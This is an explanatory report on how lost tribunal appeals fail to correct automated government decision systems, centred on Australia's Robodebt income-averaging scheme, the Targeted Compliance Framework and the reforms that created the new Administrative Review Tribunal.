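# Whether Lost Appeals Lead Agencies to Correct Automated Decision Systems

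## What it takes for a lost appeal to change an automated system

Governments use automated decision systems to decide who receives a benefit, how much they receive and who must repay money. These systems are software that uses coded rules or a statistical model to make an official decision or determine its main input. People who think the result is wrong can usually appeal to a tribunal, and agencies lose many of these appeals. The agency must then put things right for the person who won, but it may not fix whatever caused the error. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised debts against welfare recipients between 2015 and 2020, the operators lost hundreds of tribunal rulings, did not pursue any appeal against them to a conclusion, and kept using the same method.

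Case-by-case correction means carrying out the ruling for the person who won the appeal and changing nothing else. System-wide correction means changing the rule, guidance, data or code that caused the error, and correcting past decisions with the same error. An agency that corrects only case by case can obey every ruling for years while its software keeps making the same error.

### Who can correct what

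The agency owns the system, though "the agency" is often several bodies. In Australian social security, one department writes the policy and another body, Services Australia, pays the money. Elsewhere, a contractor maintains the code. A tribunal hears the appeal. In many countries it carries out merits review, which means it remakes the decision on the facts and the law rather than only checking whether the decision was legal. It can consider evidence that the agency never had, but its order normally covers one person and does not change the software.

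Higher courts and tribunals matter because they can set precedents, which are rulings that later decision-makers or tribunals must follow. In Britain, the First-tier Tribunal hears benefit appeals first, and its decisions bind nobody outside the case. The Upper Tribunal hears further appeals on points of law, and its rulings on the law bind later cases. An agency that wants a disputed point settled can bring a test case by taking one dispute to a higher body because the answer will affect many others. Ministers can change regulations, ask parliament for a new statute or fund repayments.

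Few of an agency's decisions reach these bodies. In *Mapping current issues in administrative justice*, Thomas and Tomlinson (2017) report that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions makes around 12 million social security decisions a year and that there are around 150,000 tribunal appeals, or about one for every 80 decisions.

### The case for expecting more from an appeal

The classic statement that appeals should do more than settle individual disputes comes from Sir Gerard Brennan (1996), the first president of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Twenty years after the tribunal opened, Brennan, by then Chief Justice of Australia, said its purpose was to give individuals better justice and also "to secure an improvement in primary administrative decision-making", meaning the decisions an agency makes before anyone appeals.

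Brennan did not expect this to happen by itself. In some fields the governing Act had become "no more than a footnote to divergent practice", and no doctrine of strict precedent obliged departments to follow the tribunal in later cases. The tribunal had to demonstrate the error clearly enough, and reason well enough, for officials to see that the same law bound them. Brennan thought outside review worked only where it changed the department's culture.

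Brennan had in mind human officials, who have handbooks and habits and might be persuaded by a tribunal's good reasoning. Because that reasoning has no effect on a program, the tribunal has to persuade the people who specify the system's rules, and they may have little contact with the people who read rulings.

In *Administrative Justice, Better Decisions, and Organisational Learning* (2014), the British legal scholar Robert Thomas examines what those people would have to do with a ruling. Organisational learning starts when someone inside an organisation notices that results differ from intentions and investigates on the organisation's behalf. It is complete only when the lesson is part of the organisation's routines and no longer depends on the person who learned it. A department that worked this way would treat a lost appeal as information about its decisions.

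Thomas's impression was that British departments, whose staff made the decisions, did rather little of this. They seemed to concentrate on getting through their caseload and to lose interest in a decision once they had issued it. In January 2014, the press reported that the Home Office had set the officers who defend asylum refusals a target of winning 70 per cent of appeals, with gift vouchers as the reward. Such a target rewards staff for defending a bad decision but not for finding out why it was bad, and it would do the same if software had made the refusal.

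Thomas also points out that not every lost appeal reveals a mistake. Tribunals often see new evidence or take a different view of the same evidence. Still, if appeals keep succeeding because of new evidence, the department could ask for that evidence at the start. For an automated system, that may mean an extra question on a form or a pause before the software decides.

### From the ruling to the code

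Correcting an automated system after a lost appeal takes several steps, and the process can fail at any of them. Someone has to record why the agency lost, and those reasons have to reach a person who compares cases. The agency then has to accept the ruling or contest it in a higher body. If it accepts, it has to change the rule or guidance, then change the code, and then rerun the past decisions that the old code got wrong.

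Often there are no reasons to pass on, because the parties settle. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies, examined how four of them handle tribunal cases. Its report, *Learning from merits review* (2024), records that up to 81 per cent of social security cases settled at second review, the upper of the two levels of tribunal review. None of the four agencies made a deliberate effort to analyse its settlements. The report covers merits review in general and does not separate automated decisions from those made by staff, but rulings on both go to the same legal offices. At first review, the lower level, the tribunal did give decisions, but during Robodebt it heard cases in private and did not publish its decisions, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* explains.

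When tribunals give reasons, someone has to compare them across cases, because thirty rulings that fault the same calculation can reveal a defect that would look like an isolated error in a single ruling. Thomas describes a British department that usually put the tribunal's decision in the case file and left it there unless it was considering an appeal. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the appeals branch in Australia told the Robodebt royal commission that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made in a year. That is true but a weak excuse, since comparing cases does not require one person to read them all. Services Australia has since built a system that filters tribunal outcomes by keyword. The Ombudsman welcomed the agency's efforts but could not tell from the agency's records whether staff discussions of significant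 cases were changing decisions at the operational level.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), a Dutch study, shows how the same gap could arise around a rule engine, software that applies coded legal rules to a person's data. The researchers examined Avola, which advises a municipality's caseworkers on who qualifies for welfare. A complaint about a decision goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. For the software to change, someone must then file a change request, and the outside developer must act on it. The municipality kept no error metrics, and in its own rights assessment it called errors "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". If each caseworker handles complaints singly, nobody sees the pattern or files the request, and the error stays. The researchers modelled this scenario from documents, interviews and workshops.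 They did not observe it happening, and it concerns complaints, not tribunal appeals. But an appeal sent back to a single caseworker would face the same difficulty.

If the pattern does come to light, the agency can apply the ruling to everyone or appeal to a higher body for a binding answer. The Ombudsman found that agencies often did neither. When they lost a case they did not regard as significant, they were reluctant to appeal even if they thought the tribunal had the law wrong, because carrying out the decision cost less than fighting it. They also rarely started test cases. The Ombudsman attributed this to cost and to a belief that tribunal decisions are inconsistent anyway, and did not accuse the agencies of avoiding precedent. The effect is still much the same, because the agency pays and the case closes without a higher body ruling on the point.

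Agencies can behave differently. Since the mid-1990s the Australian Taxation Office has run a programme that pays the legal costs of taxpayers whose disputes could settle a contentious point of tax law. At the other extreme, an agency practising non-acquiescence, a policy familiar from the United States, obeys a ruling for the parties to it but refuses to apply it to anyone else. Robodebt's operators had no such declared policy but "felt free to reject the reasoning", according to the royal commission, as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

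An agency that accepts a ruling must then turn it into an instruction. This can fail when the lessons do not move between offices. At the agencies the Ombudsman examined, the lessons of tribunal cases frequently stayed with the lawyers. It can also fail when guidance reaches only one person at a time. Thomas and Tomlinson describe a guidance team at the Department for Work and Pensions that used to answer queries from human decision-makers individually, so each answer improved only one decision-maker on one issue. The team later began sending queries back through managers to find out whether a whole group needed training.

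An automated system can remain unchanged even after a clear change in the law. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is a largely automated scheme that stops the payments of job seekers who miss appointments or other required tasks. Until April 2022, the law said that the decision-maker "must" reduce or cancel the payment after repeated failures without a reasonable excuse. Parliament changed the word to "may", which required someone to consider whether cancellation was the right response, but nobody changed the software. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) traces the failure to two teams in the employment department. The policy staff thought the lawyers understood how the automation worked, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the amendment did. Services Australia asked about the missing "must" and called a meeting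 on it "critically important", but raised no further concerns once the department assured it that no process would change. By July 2024, the system had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people. It cancelled another 45 after the department's head had ordered a pause.

The trigger in that case was a statute rather than a lost appeal. The department had itself given the drafting instructions for the amendment, yet the new wording took more than two years to affect what the computer did. A tribunal's ruling on one person's case has much less backing, so if anything the episode is more worrying for appeals.

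Changing the code also takes time. The department's secretary told a Senate committee that fixing the system needed an extended period, Shepparton News reported. A Deloitte review cited by the Ombudsman had found that earlier changes were harming job seekers in unexpected ways, so a rushed fix was also risky.

People already harmed by the old code still need a remedy. The Ombudsman recommended that the agencies plan for large-scale repair, "not only case-by-case". In December 2025, the employment department (DEWR) announced money for compensation in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*. Rerunning old cases is easy when the corrected rule needs only data that the agency already holds. Here the rule needed a judgement about each person's circumstances that no official had made at the time. According to Shepparton News, many recipients had to find detailed historical documents to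 get their money back.

### Why automation raises the stakes

When people decide by hand, their mistakes vary. One officer misreads a payslip and the next does not, and an experienced clerk may ignore bad guidance. A coded error repeats for everyone whose data meet the same conditions. In April 2020, the employment department's own IT staff found a fault that had kept an estimated 1,165 job seekers in the compliance scheme's penalty phase for too long.

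Clerks cannot depart from the code either. In the compliance scheme, an official still judged whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. But once the official recorded that there was none, the computer immediately cancelled the payment, so the official had no chance to exercise the new discretion. The royal commission similarly described Robodebt as business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

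The same uniformity should make errors easier to correct. An appeal that exposes a faulty line of code reveals the error in every case that ran through that line, whereas an appeal against one official's judgement reveals little about another's. One edit to the code also prevents the error in future cases without retraining thousands of staff. For coded rules, a single well-reasoned ruling can therefore be enough to start a system-wide correction.

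A statistical model, by contrast, learns its behaviour from past cases, so there may be no faulty line of code to find. One overturned decision shows that the model was wrong about one person. To correct the model, the agency has to retrain it on cases whose right answers are known, change its inputs, or change the score at which it acts, and then check whether its errors have fallen overall. Lost appeals are the obvious source of known answers, but they are a poor sample of the model's decisions.

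Thomas notes that many people decide against appealing for reasons unrelated to the quality of the decision, such as a lack of confidence or advice. People whom the software overpays also have little reason to appeal. If a model makes errors at the same rate in two towns but only one has an advice centre, most successful appeals will come from that town. A model retrained on those appeals would learn mainly about that town's residents, and an official counting the appeals would wrongly conclude that the model made more errors there.

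Researchers on algorithmic harm have faced this problem with voluntary reports, which, like appeals, depend on the affected person coming forward. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that individual reports can uncover harms but that someone must aggregate them before anyone can act. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) adds that a reporting system has to adjust for differences in how readily people report. How far it can adjust depends on assumptions about reporting behaviour. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) sets out assumptions under which reports support conclusions about true rates of harm, and its method correctly identified the worse-affected groups in data on vaccine incidents and mortgage decisions. An agency can therefore use a biased sample to decide where to look, but to learn how often the model errs, it would do better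 to check a random sample of all its decisions, including those nobody challenged.

### When leaving the error alone is cheaper

An agency can save money by correcting only the cases it loses, as an invented example shows. Its software makes 100,000 decisions a year. Because of one bad rule, 20,000 of them are wrong, and each underpays someone by £2,000, for a total of £40 million. Tribunals overturn 500 of these decisions, so the agency repays £1 million and keeps £39 million, having corrected 2.5 per cent of its errors. Its statistics show that tribunals overturned only 0.5 per cent of all decisions, which looks good even though 20 per cent were wrong.

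Fighting appeals also costs money, but too little to change the comparison. Thomas puts the cost of 308,033 British appeals over a sickness benefit in 2013–14 at £69.9 million, or about £227 each. Claimants won 44 per cent of them. At that rate, 500 wins would take about 1,136 hearings and cost roughly £260,000. Even if the agency paid all of that, correcting cases one by one would cost £1.26 million, compared with £40 million plus the cost of the repair. Repairs can be expensive. *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (The Point, 2026) reports that the Australian government has set aside A$44 million to fix known problems in the compliance scheme, largely for human decision-makers.

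Correcting errors case by case is generally cheaper for an agency than repairing the system if the repair, plus the money owed to people who did not appeal, would cost more than the appeals it would prevent. When an error favours claimants, the agency loses money while the rule is in use, so it has a strong financial reason to fix the rule even if no one appeals.

Thomas mentions a proposed "polluter pays" rule, under which departments would contribute to the cost of appeals according to how many they lose, but the government of the day did not seem keen. In the invented case, the charge would have to reach £78,000 per lost appeal, far more than any hearing costs, before repaying everyone became cheaper. A binding precedent is a more serious threat because it can make the whole £39 million payable. But if the agency puts the chance of that at one in four, the expected cost is under £10 million,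 so waiting is still cheaper. At those odds, losing would have to cost £156 million, including interest, compensation and legal costs, before immediate repayment became the cheaper option.

This reasoning assumes that the agency and the treasury share one budget and that somebody has done the calculation. An agency that never compares its lost appeals does not know about the other 19,500 people and may sincerely believe that its software is wrong one time in two hundred.

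## Robodebt's hundreds of adverse rulings and no completed appeal

The Department of Human Services ran Robodebt and paid benefits under the name Centrelink. In April 2017, one of its officials sent its chief counsel a summary of tribunal rulings on the scheme. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, had held legal advice since 2014 that the scheme's method might not comply with the law. The method stayed in use until November 2019. A Royal Commission later investigated how that happened. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) sets out the findings by chapter.

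### How averaging produced debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but Robodebt used an average. Justice Emilios Kyrou described this method, called income averaging, in a speech published by the Federal Court of Australia. The department took the income an employer had reported to the tax office, divided it evenly among the fortnights it covered, and treated the result as the person's true income for each one. If the averaged figure was higher than the income the person had reported, the department asked for an explanation. If it received none, or was not satisfied with the answer, it claimed back the benefit it thought it had overpaid and added a 10 per cent "recovery fee".

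A hypothetical casual worker earns A$1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights and has no work for the other sixteen. She claims nothing while she is working. When she is out of work, she truthfully reports no earnings and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which is exactly what the law allows. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight.

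The tax office's record shows that she earned A$13,000 in the year. Dividing by 26 gives A$500 for every fortnight, including the sixteen in which she had no work. An income of A$500 would have reduced her benefit by A$200 in each of those sixteen fortnights, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$3,200, and the recovery fee brings her debt to A$3,520. Averaging is accurate for people with steady wages, which most people who claim benefits between casual jobs do not have.

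The department had evidence of the problem before Robodebt started. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with debts staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95 per cent of the averaged figures were different, according to the Attorney-General's Department. That percentage presumably includes small differences as well as large ones. Staff had previously used averaging fairly rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information suggesting the result was reliable.

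Robodebt was also only partly automated. The scheme began in July 2015 with staff making the calculations, moved online in 2016, and from early 2017 required a manual step before the department calculated a debt from averaged income. Some of the tribunal's rulings may therefore concern debts that an official calculated. Those rulings still apply to the automated debts because the tribunal objected to the formula, which gave the same answer whether a person or a computer applied it.

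### Two levels of review

A person who disputed a debt first had to ask the department to reconsider it. The next step was first review, where a tribunal member questioned the applicant in private and the department did not normally attend. The Administrative Review Council's *Social Security Issues Paper* traces first review to a separate body, the Social Security Appeals Tribunal, which became part of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in 2015. In a speech on the Federal Court of Australia's website, Kyrou gives privacy and history as the reasons the tribunal did not publish first-review decisions.

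Either side had a right to second review if it was unhappy with the first result, and did not have to show that the tribunal had made a legal error. The tribunal then heard the case afresh. Both sides had to appear, and the tribunal usually published its decision.

This gave the department a good deal of control over whether averaging reached a hearing whose result the public could read. Recipients who won at first review had no reason to go further, so only the department could appeal those cases. Recipients who lost could ask for second review, but the department could offer to settle, as happens in most social security cases at that level.

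The tribunal bears some of the responsibility. The Royal Commission saw no obvious reason why the tribunal could not have published important first-review decisions with the names removed. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, had made the same complaint while the scheme was still running. In *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018), a post on the public law blog AUSPUBLAW, he blamed the tribunal's leadership for publishing no anonymised cases, and Centrelink for what looked like a deliberate policy of not seeking second review. He concluded that the tribunal was administering justice in secret and had no influence on how the department made decisions.

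### How many rulings there were

Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal questioned averaging as evidence of a person's income or of a debt in 431 first-review decisions. In about 114 others, it accepted that averaging was appropriate in the circumstances. The department lost about four in five of the cases in which the tribunal took a position on the method.

In all 431 rulings, the tribunal was not satisfied that the department had calculated the debt accurately, because the department had used averaging for at least part of the sum. Only some of the rulings went on to hold that debts raised in this way were unlawful. The count also includes rulings from the two years after the scheme closed in June 2020, so its operators did not have all 431 when they were deciding whether to continue.

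Other figures include 424, which the minister for government services, Bill Shorten, gave in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, and 220, which Carney has used. The differences are unsurprising because the department had not labelled Robodebt cases in its files, as Carney (2026) explains in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*. To find them for the Royal Commission, staff had to open debt files and look for suspicious runs of identical fortnightly earnings, which are rare among people with irregular work. A count will vary with the dates it covers, how many files staff managed to inspect, and whether it includes rulings that doubted one calculation without condemning the method. For 2016 to 2022, 431 is the figure to use because it comes from the Royal Commission's own compilation. Nobody could make such a count for the department's internal reviews, so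 the number of people who gave up at that stage remains unknown.

All of the counts are tiny compared with the scheme. Robodebt raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people, and Carney calculates that about one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal. The government eventually had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, or roughly A$2,200 for each debt. If the 431 debts were of average size, losing all of them cost the department less than A$1 million, so it could carry out every ruling in full at little expense.

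### The decision of 8 March 2017

Carney's ruling of 8 March 2017 is the best documented of these rulings. Before deciding the case, he used a statutory power to require the department to make submissions on particular questions of law, and he invited it to take part in the hearing. The department sent written submissions but did not attend. It left two of his questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful.

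Carney set the department's decision aside. He held that an average calculated from tax data was not enough evidence to prove an overpayment, and that no debt could arise in law without that proof. He sent the case back and directed the department to recalculate any debt from fortnightly salary records, which it had legal powers to obtain, rather than by averaging. The recipient might still owe something under that calculation.

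The department could easily follow those directions for one person, but following them for everyone would have undone the scheme, because compliance officers would have had to go back to asking employers for pay records. Robodebt was cheap to run because the software was designed to avoid that work, leaving recipients to disprove the department's figure.

After the ruling, a lawyer at the department prepared an "Advice on Further Administrative Review", the standard document for deciding whether to appeal. The lawyer found no error of law and no grounds for appeal, and a second lawyer agreed. The department did not need to show an error of law to get a second review, so the advice was close to an admission that Carney was right. Elizabeth Bundy, the manager of the appeals branch, agreed when the Royal Commission suggested this to her. The New Daily reported from the hearing that she had never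 read the ruling.

Bundy sent the chief counsel, Annette Musolino, the summary of tribunal cases on 19 April 2017 and an updated version on 18 May. The update included Carney's ruling and recorded that there were no grounds to appeal it. Musolino later accepted that she had been responsible for setting up a system to monitor the legal issues in tribunal decisions, and that she had not done so.

The ruling came when stopping would have been easier, because the department had already suspended some of its use of averaged tax data. After heavy public criticism, it had done so from February 2017 for people who had received an initial letter but had not started or finished the review. It lifted the suspension in August. Over the next three financial years, according to the Attorney-General's Department, 52 to 66 per cent of the scheme's debt calculations used averaging.

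Outsiders who might have used the ruling did not know about it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating Robodebt at the time, seems to have been unaware of the tribunal's decisions. In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman gave substantial weight to an assurance from the head of Social Services that the scheme met its legal requirements. Both departments then cited that report to defend the scheme.

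One of Carney's decisions did reach the top of Human Services a year later. In February 2018, Musolino told Renée Leon, the department's new secretary, about a case that contained criticism of the scheme. Leon replied, "Did we make an error?" and asked for a copy. Musolino sent Carney's decision, along with her opinion that the department had made no error because it had relied on the information available at the time. When Leon later asked for reassurance that the scheme was lawful, Musolino said that decision-makers could rely on the best available evidence. The Royal Commission criticised this answer. Evidence has to be capable of supporting the decision, and an average cannot prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight, even if the department has nothing better.

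This exchange is hard to explain as a failure of communication, because the ruling reached the head of the agency and she asked the right question. She then relied on her chief lawyer for the answer, which the Royal Commission thought reasonable for someone new to the job. The Commission also noted that if Musolino had given frank advice in 2018, it would have raised the question of why she had not done so in 2017.

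### The appeal that Social Services dropped

On 4 May 2018, the tribunal decided another case against the department. This time the internal advice considered more than legal error. It recommended against an appeal because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and risk undermining the scheme's whole approach. An email listed in the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Document library*, apparently about the same case, has "no appeal recommended" in its subject line and gives 12 June 2018 as the appeal deadline.

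An appeal began, but Social Services discontinued it. The Royal Commission described this as the department's only active part in handling the tribunal's rulings. Continuing the appeal would have meant defending averaging at a hearing with both sides present, and the decision would most likely have been published.

The May 2018 advice is the clearest evidence that officials saw publicity as a reason not to appeal, but it is one document about one case. In the other advices, the lawyers' stated reason was that the tribunal had made no legal error, and they may have sincerely believed that this settled the matter. Whichever reason applied, the department should have stopped using averaging if the tribunal was right, or argued its case at second review if it thought the tribunal was wrong. It did neither, which Carney calls the "gaming" of review. Carney is hardly a neutral observer, since he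 wrote rulings that the department disregarded, but the May 2018 advice supports him.

### What "no precedent" meant

First-review decisions set no precedent, and the department relied heavily on that. A decision did not oblige another tribunal member to decide a similar case the same way, and it did not by itself cancel anyone else's debt. It was still binding in its own case, including any directions about how to recalculate the debt.

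Second review would have changed this less than one might expect, because its decisions did not bind later tribunal members as a court's rulings do. A loss there would still have mattered in practice, because the decision would probably have been public. Recipients could have quoted it, their lawyers could have built on its reasoning, and other tribunal members could have read a decision made after the department had put its best case.

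Only a court could settle what the law required for everyone. The department could have gone to second review and, if it lost, taken the legal question to the Federal Court. A recipient could also ask the Federal Court for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether the decision was lawful but does not remake it. But the recipient would need lawyers and risk having to pay legal costs, which is a lot to take on over a debt of a couple of thousand dollars.

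Courts can move quickly on such questions. Carney points to *Green v Daniels*, a 1977 case about the government's refusal to pay unemployment benefits to school leavers over the summer. The High Court ruled within months, even though Australia had not yet built most of the administrative review system meant to make such challenges easier.

### Masterton, Amato and the end of averaging

The first serious court challenge to Robodebt came almost two years after Carney's ruling, when Madeleine Masterton, a former benefit recipient, applied to the Federal Court on 4 February 2019. Five days later, the department recalculated her debt. Masterton wanted a ruling on averaging, but once an agency replaces or withdraws an averaged debt, it can argue that the court has nothing left to decide.

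By 27 March the department had draft advice from the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's legal service, that Masterton had good prospects of success. It could have conceded the case or let the court decide it. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission found that the department's strategy was instead to avoid a judgment on averaging and not reveal its own legal position. The Commission did not accuse Leon of bad faith, because she was acting on her officials' advice.

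It was more critical of what Leon had told the Ombudsman. A draft of the Ombudsman's follow-up report on Robodebt contained a section on whether the scheme was legal. On 8 March 2019, Leon wrote that the legal position was "not uncertain" and that publishing the section might influence the court. The Ombudsman removed it. When the draft legal advice arrived less than three weeks later, Leon did not correct what she had said. The Masterton case gave the department a reason to keep the question of legality out of a public report, while the department was also trying to keep it from the judge.

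Deanna Amato, represented by Victoria Legal Aid, filed a similar case on 6 June 2019, and the government again tried to avoid a ruling on averaging. The draft advice had recommended asking senior counsel, possibly the Solicitor-General, about the whole scheme, but the department took five months to prepare and deliver that request. The Solicitor-General's opinion arrived on 24 September and confirmed that the scheme's use of averaging did not comply with the law. In October, counsel advised that the government had no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim and should make every effort to resolve it.

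The responsible minister, Stuart Robert, did not learn of the Solicitor-General's opinion until 29 October 2019. On 19 November, he announced that the department would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging. The government conceded Amato's case, and on 27 November Justice Davies made orders establishing that her debt was unlawful. No probative evidence had supported the debt, so the decision to raise it was legally irrational. Carney had reached essentially the same conclusion about averaged tax data 32 months earlier.

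The government changed course because it faced the prospect of a public judgment that it could not confine to one person. The 431 rulings had never created that prospect, and more of them would not have either. Two recipients with lawyers created it, even though the department tried to end both cases before a judge could rule.

A class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, began on the day of the minister's announcement. The Commonwealth Ombudsman quotes Justice Murphy's 2021 judgment, in which he said that the government could have avoided the hardship and distress if it had "paid heed to the Tribunal decisions" or appealed to a court. His reasoning left the government free to dispute the Tribunal's rulings, provided that it asked a court to decide.

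Delay was also expensive for the government. It had budgeted for savings of A$4.772 billion. The Attorney-General's Department puts the actual savings at about A$406 million, against costs of A$971 million for running, suspending and winding back the scheme. In June 2026, the Federal Court approved a further settlement that added A$475 million in compensation.

### The officials' explanations

The department's main defence was that tribunal members disagreed about averaging, so it was free to prefer the view of those who accepted it. The 114 decisions in its favour gave this defence some basis. But the commissioner found that the members who made those decisions had not examined the legislation in the way Carney had, The Canberra Times reported. The department's own lawyers had also found no legal error in the adverse decisions. The department had contributed to the disagreement by not telling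 members about the adverse rulings. A member hearing an averaging case in 2018 could easily have not known that colleagues had rejected the method many times and that the department had never pressed a challenge. In any case, a split among tribunal members is a good reason to bring a test case.

A second explanation was concern for recipients. If the department had appealed, someone who had just won would have faced another hearing, this time with the department on the other side. That burden is real, but the Royal Commission thought that "one is entitled to be cynical" about the department's concern, since the lawyer who wrote the May 2018 advice did not seem to have recipients' welfare foremost in mind. Even if the concern was genuine, the government's litigation principles required officials to weigh it against wider interests, and the legality of an entire programme was at stake. The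 department could also have reduced the burden by paying the recipient's legal costs, as the tax office does in its test cases.

The Royal Commission's findings also largely refute Bundy's defence that there were too many decisions to read. Her branch had already picked out the relevant cases and summarised them, and the Commission inferred that their significance was obvious to her. It would have expected someone in her position to read the March 2017 ruling and, if necessary, get legal advice about what it meant for other debts. The Commission attributed this failure to a departmental culture that did not allow officials to reflect on serious challenges to the scheme.

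Her point is stronger as a criticism of the department than as a defence of her own conduct. The two departments' shared procedures dealt mainly with individual decisions and gave nobody the task of tracking legal principles across cases or using them to improve later decisions. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) therefore recommended that both departments set up systems to bring significant rulings to senior officials' attention, and that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance decisions that raise important points of law or policy. Parliament has since created a new tribunal with duties of this kind.

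Officials also defended averaging as a "last resort", used only when recipients had not supplied better information. The Royal Commission regarded this as irrelevant. An average could be acceptable if other evidence, such as the recipient's confirmation, showed that the person's income was steady, but a recipient's silence did not show this. Many people in the scheme had irregular earnings but no longer had old payslips or had never answered the department's letters.

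### Duties that did not depend on precedent

Even without precedent, the department had to act as a model litigant. This duty applies to Australian government agencies and requires them to conduct legal disputes fairly rather than simply try to win. Before the tribunal, it includes making sure the member has all the relevant information and pointing out arguments for the other side that the member seems to have missed.

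The department did not tell tribunal members about the earlier rulings against averaging, or that it had not appealed them. The Royal Commission considered both facts relevant because a member might want to adopt the reasoning in the rulings, and the lack of appeals strongly indicated that the department had little confidence in its own position. The Commission rejected the government's submission that withholding this information did not breach the model litigant obligation. Kyrou agreed with the Commission in the speech that the Federal Court of Australia published.

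This duty mattered more at first review than it would have in an ordinary court. Hearings were private, the department was absent, and members could not rely on a published body of decisions. Recipients were very unlikely to know about anyone else's case. The department was formally a party to every Robodebt dispute, so it alone was well placed to tell the tribunal what had happened in the others.

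The law also required the secretary, when administering social security, to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, whether or not they set a precedent. The secretary could disagree with the tribunal but could not ignore its decisions. The Royal Commission found that nobody had informed the secretary of the adverse rulings, so the secretary could not have complied. Kyrou treats the two departments as one, but the finding presumably refers to the head of Social Services, which administered the legislation, since Leon at Human Services had received at least one of Carney's decisions.

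Another safeguard failed in the same way. Human Services had to tell the Office of Legal Services Coordination, which oversees the government's legal work, about Robodebt proceedings and the legal advice it prepared after tribunal decisions. It reported none of the tribunal's decisions about the scheme, and the office had no power to compel a report. In January 2017 the office asked whether Robodebt raised a significant legal issue, but it dropped the matter after a conversation with Musolino that neither side recorded.

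The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026), the latter's report, found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials during the preparation of the 2015 cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Neither finding was about the handling of tribunal rulings. The closest the investigation came to that subject was Leon's questioning of Musolino in 2018, and it found that Musolino had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The Royal Commission had not referred the decisions not to appeal for investigation.

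## Australia's new tribunal and its duty to report systemic error

Parliament responded to the Royal Commission by replacing the tribunal that had heard the Robodebt cases. The Administrative Review Tribunal opened on 14 October 2024 with its predecessor's staff, offices and unfinished cases, but wider duties. According to the Administrative Review Tribunal's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025), the old tribunal had no formal way of reporting a problem that recurred across many of its cases. The Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024 includes better government decision-making among the new tribunal's objectives and makes its president responsible for telling ministers and agencies about systemic issues.

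Kyrou became the tribunal's first president. In a March 2024 speech published by the Federal Court of Australia, given while the Act was still a bill, he identified five mechanisms that he thought would prevent another Robodebt. Each addresses a particular failure in that scheme and depends on someone's judgement.

| Mechanism in the 2024 Act | Robodebt failure | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
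| The president reports systemic issues to ministers, agencies and the Administrative Review Council | The department kept the adverse rulings to itself | Someone at the tribunal noticing the pattern |
| A Guidance and Appeals Panel decides important cases, and other members must consider its decisions | No first-review ruling carried weight beyond its own case | The president choosing the right case, and the case not settling |
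| The restored Administrative Review Council can investigate systemic issues | The government had cut the Council's funding in the 2015–16 budget | The Council agreeing to investigate, and the government acting on its advice |
| The tribunal can order an agency to attend a hearing | The department stayed away from Carney's hearing | A member seeing a reason to make the order |
| The tribunal must publish decisions with significant legal or policy implications | The tribunal did not publish first-review decisions | The president recognising that a decision is significant |

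The Guidance and Appeals Panel is the biggest change. The president can send it a case that raises an issue of significance to administrative decision-making, before or after the tribunal has ruled. Two or three members hear the case, including the president or a deputy president, and the agency must take part. Their ruling normally becomes a "guidance decision". Members who are not judges must have regard to it in later cases that raise similar facts or issues, but they may disagree with it.

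The Administrative Review Council is an advisory body that includes the tribunal's president, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner. When it reports on a problem, the Attorney-General must table the report in both houses of parliament. Legislators can therefore learn about a fault in an automated system even if the agency does not want them to. The Royal Commission thought a working Council could have monitored the Robodebt rulings and investigated the department.

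The new Act is weaker than the old one in one respect, because it narrows the department's duty to help the tribunal. The department used to have to use its best endeavours to help, even in first reviews it did not attend. The Royal Commission thought this included telling members about earlier rulings that questioned the scheme's legality. The Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry Issues Paper* points out that an agency not taking part in a case now has to help only with steps that the Act or the tribunal requires, such as handing over documents. The law treats the Department of Social Services as not taking part in first reviews unless the tribunal orders otherwise or the department asks to join.

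The separate model litigant duty still applies, but it also applied during Robodebt. A tribunal member can order the department to say whether it has lost similar cases, but a member who does not suspect a pattern has little reason to do so.

There is a good argument for keeping the department out of first-review hearings. Legal assistance groups told parliament that its absence makes first review easier for people who have no lawyer or have had bad experiences with Centrelink. The original bill would have merged the two levels of review and made the department take part by default. The government amended it to keep both levels after critics raised concerns in the parliamentary inquiries. But other people with the same kind of debt would benefit if the tribunal member knew about the other cases. A written list of contrary rulings, filed with the department's documents, would give the member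 that information without the department having to attend.

### Kyrou's account of March 2017

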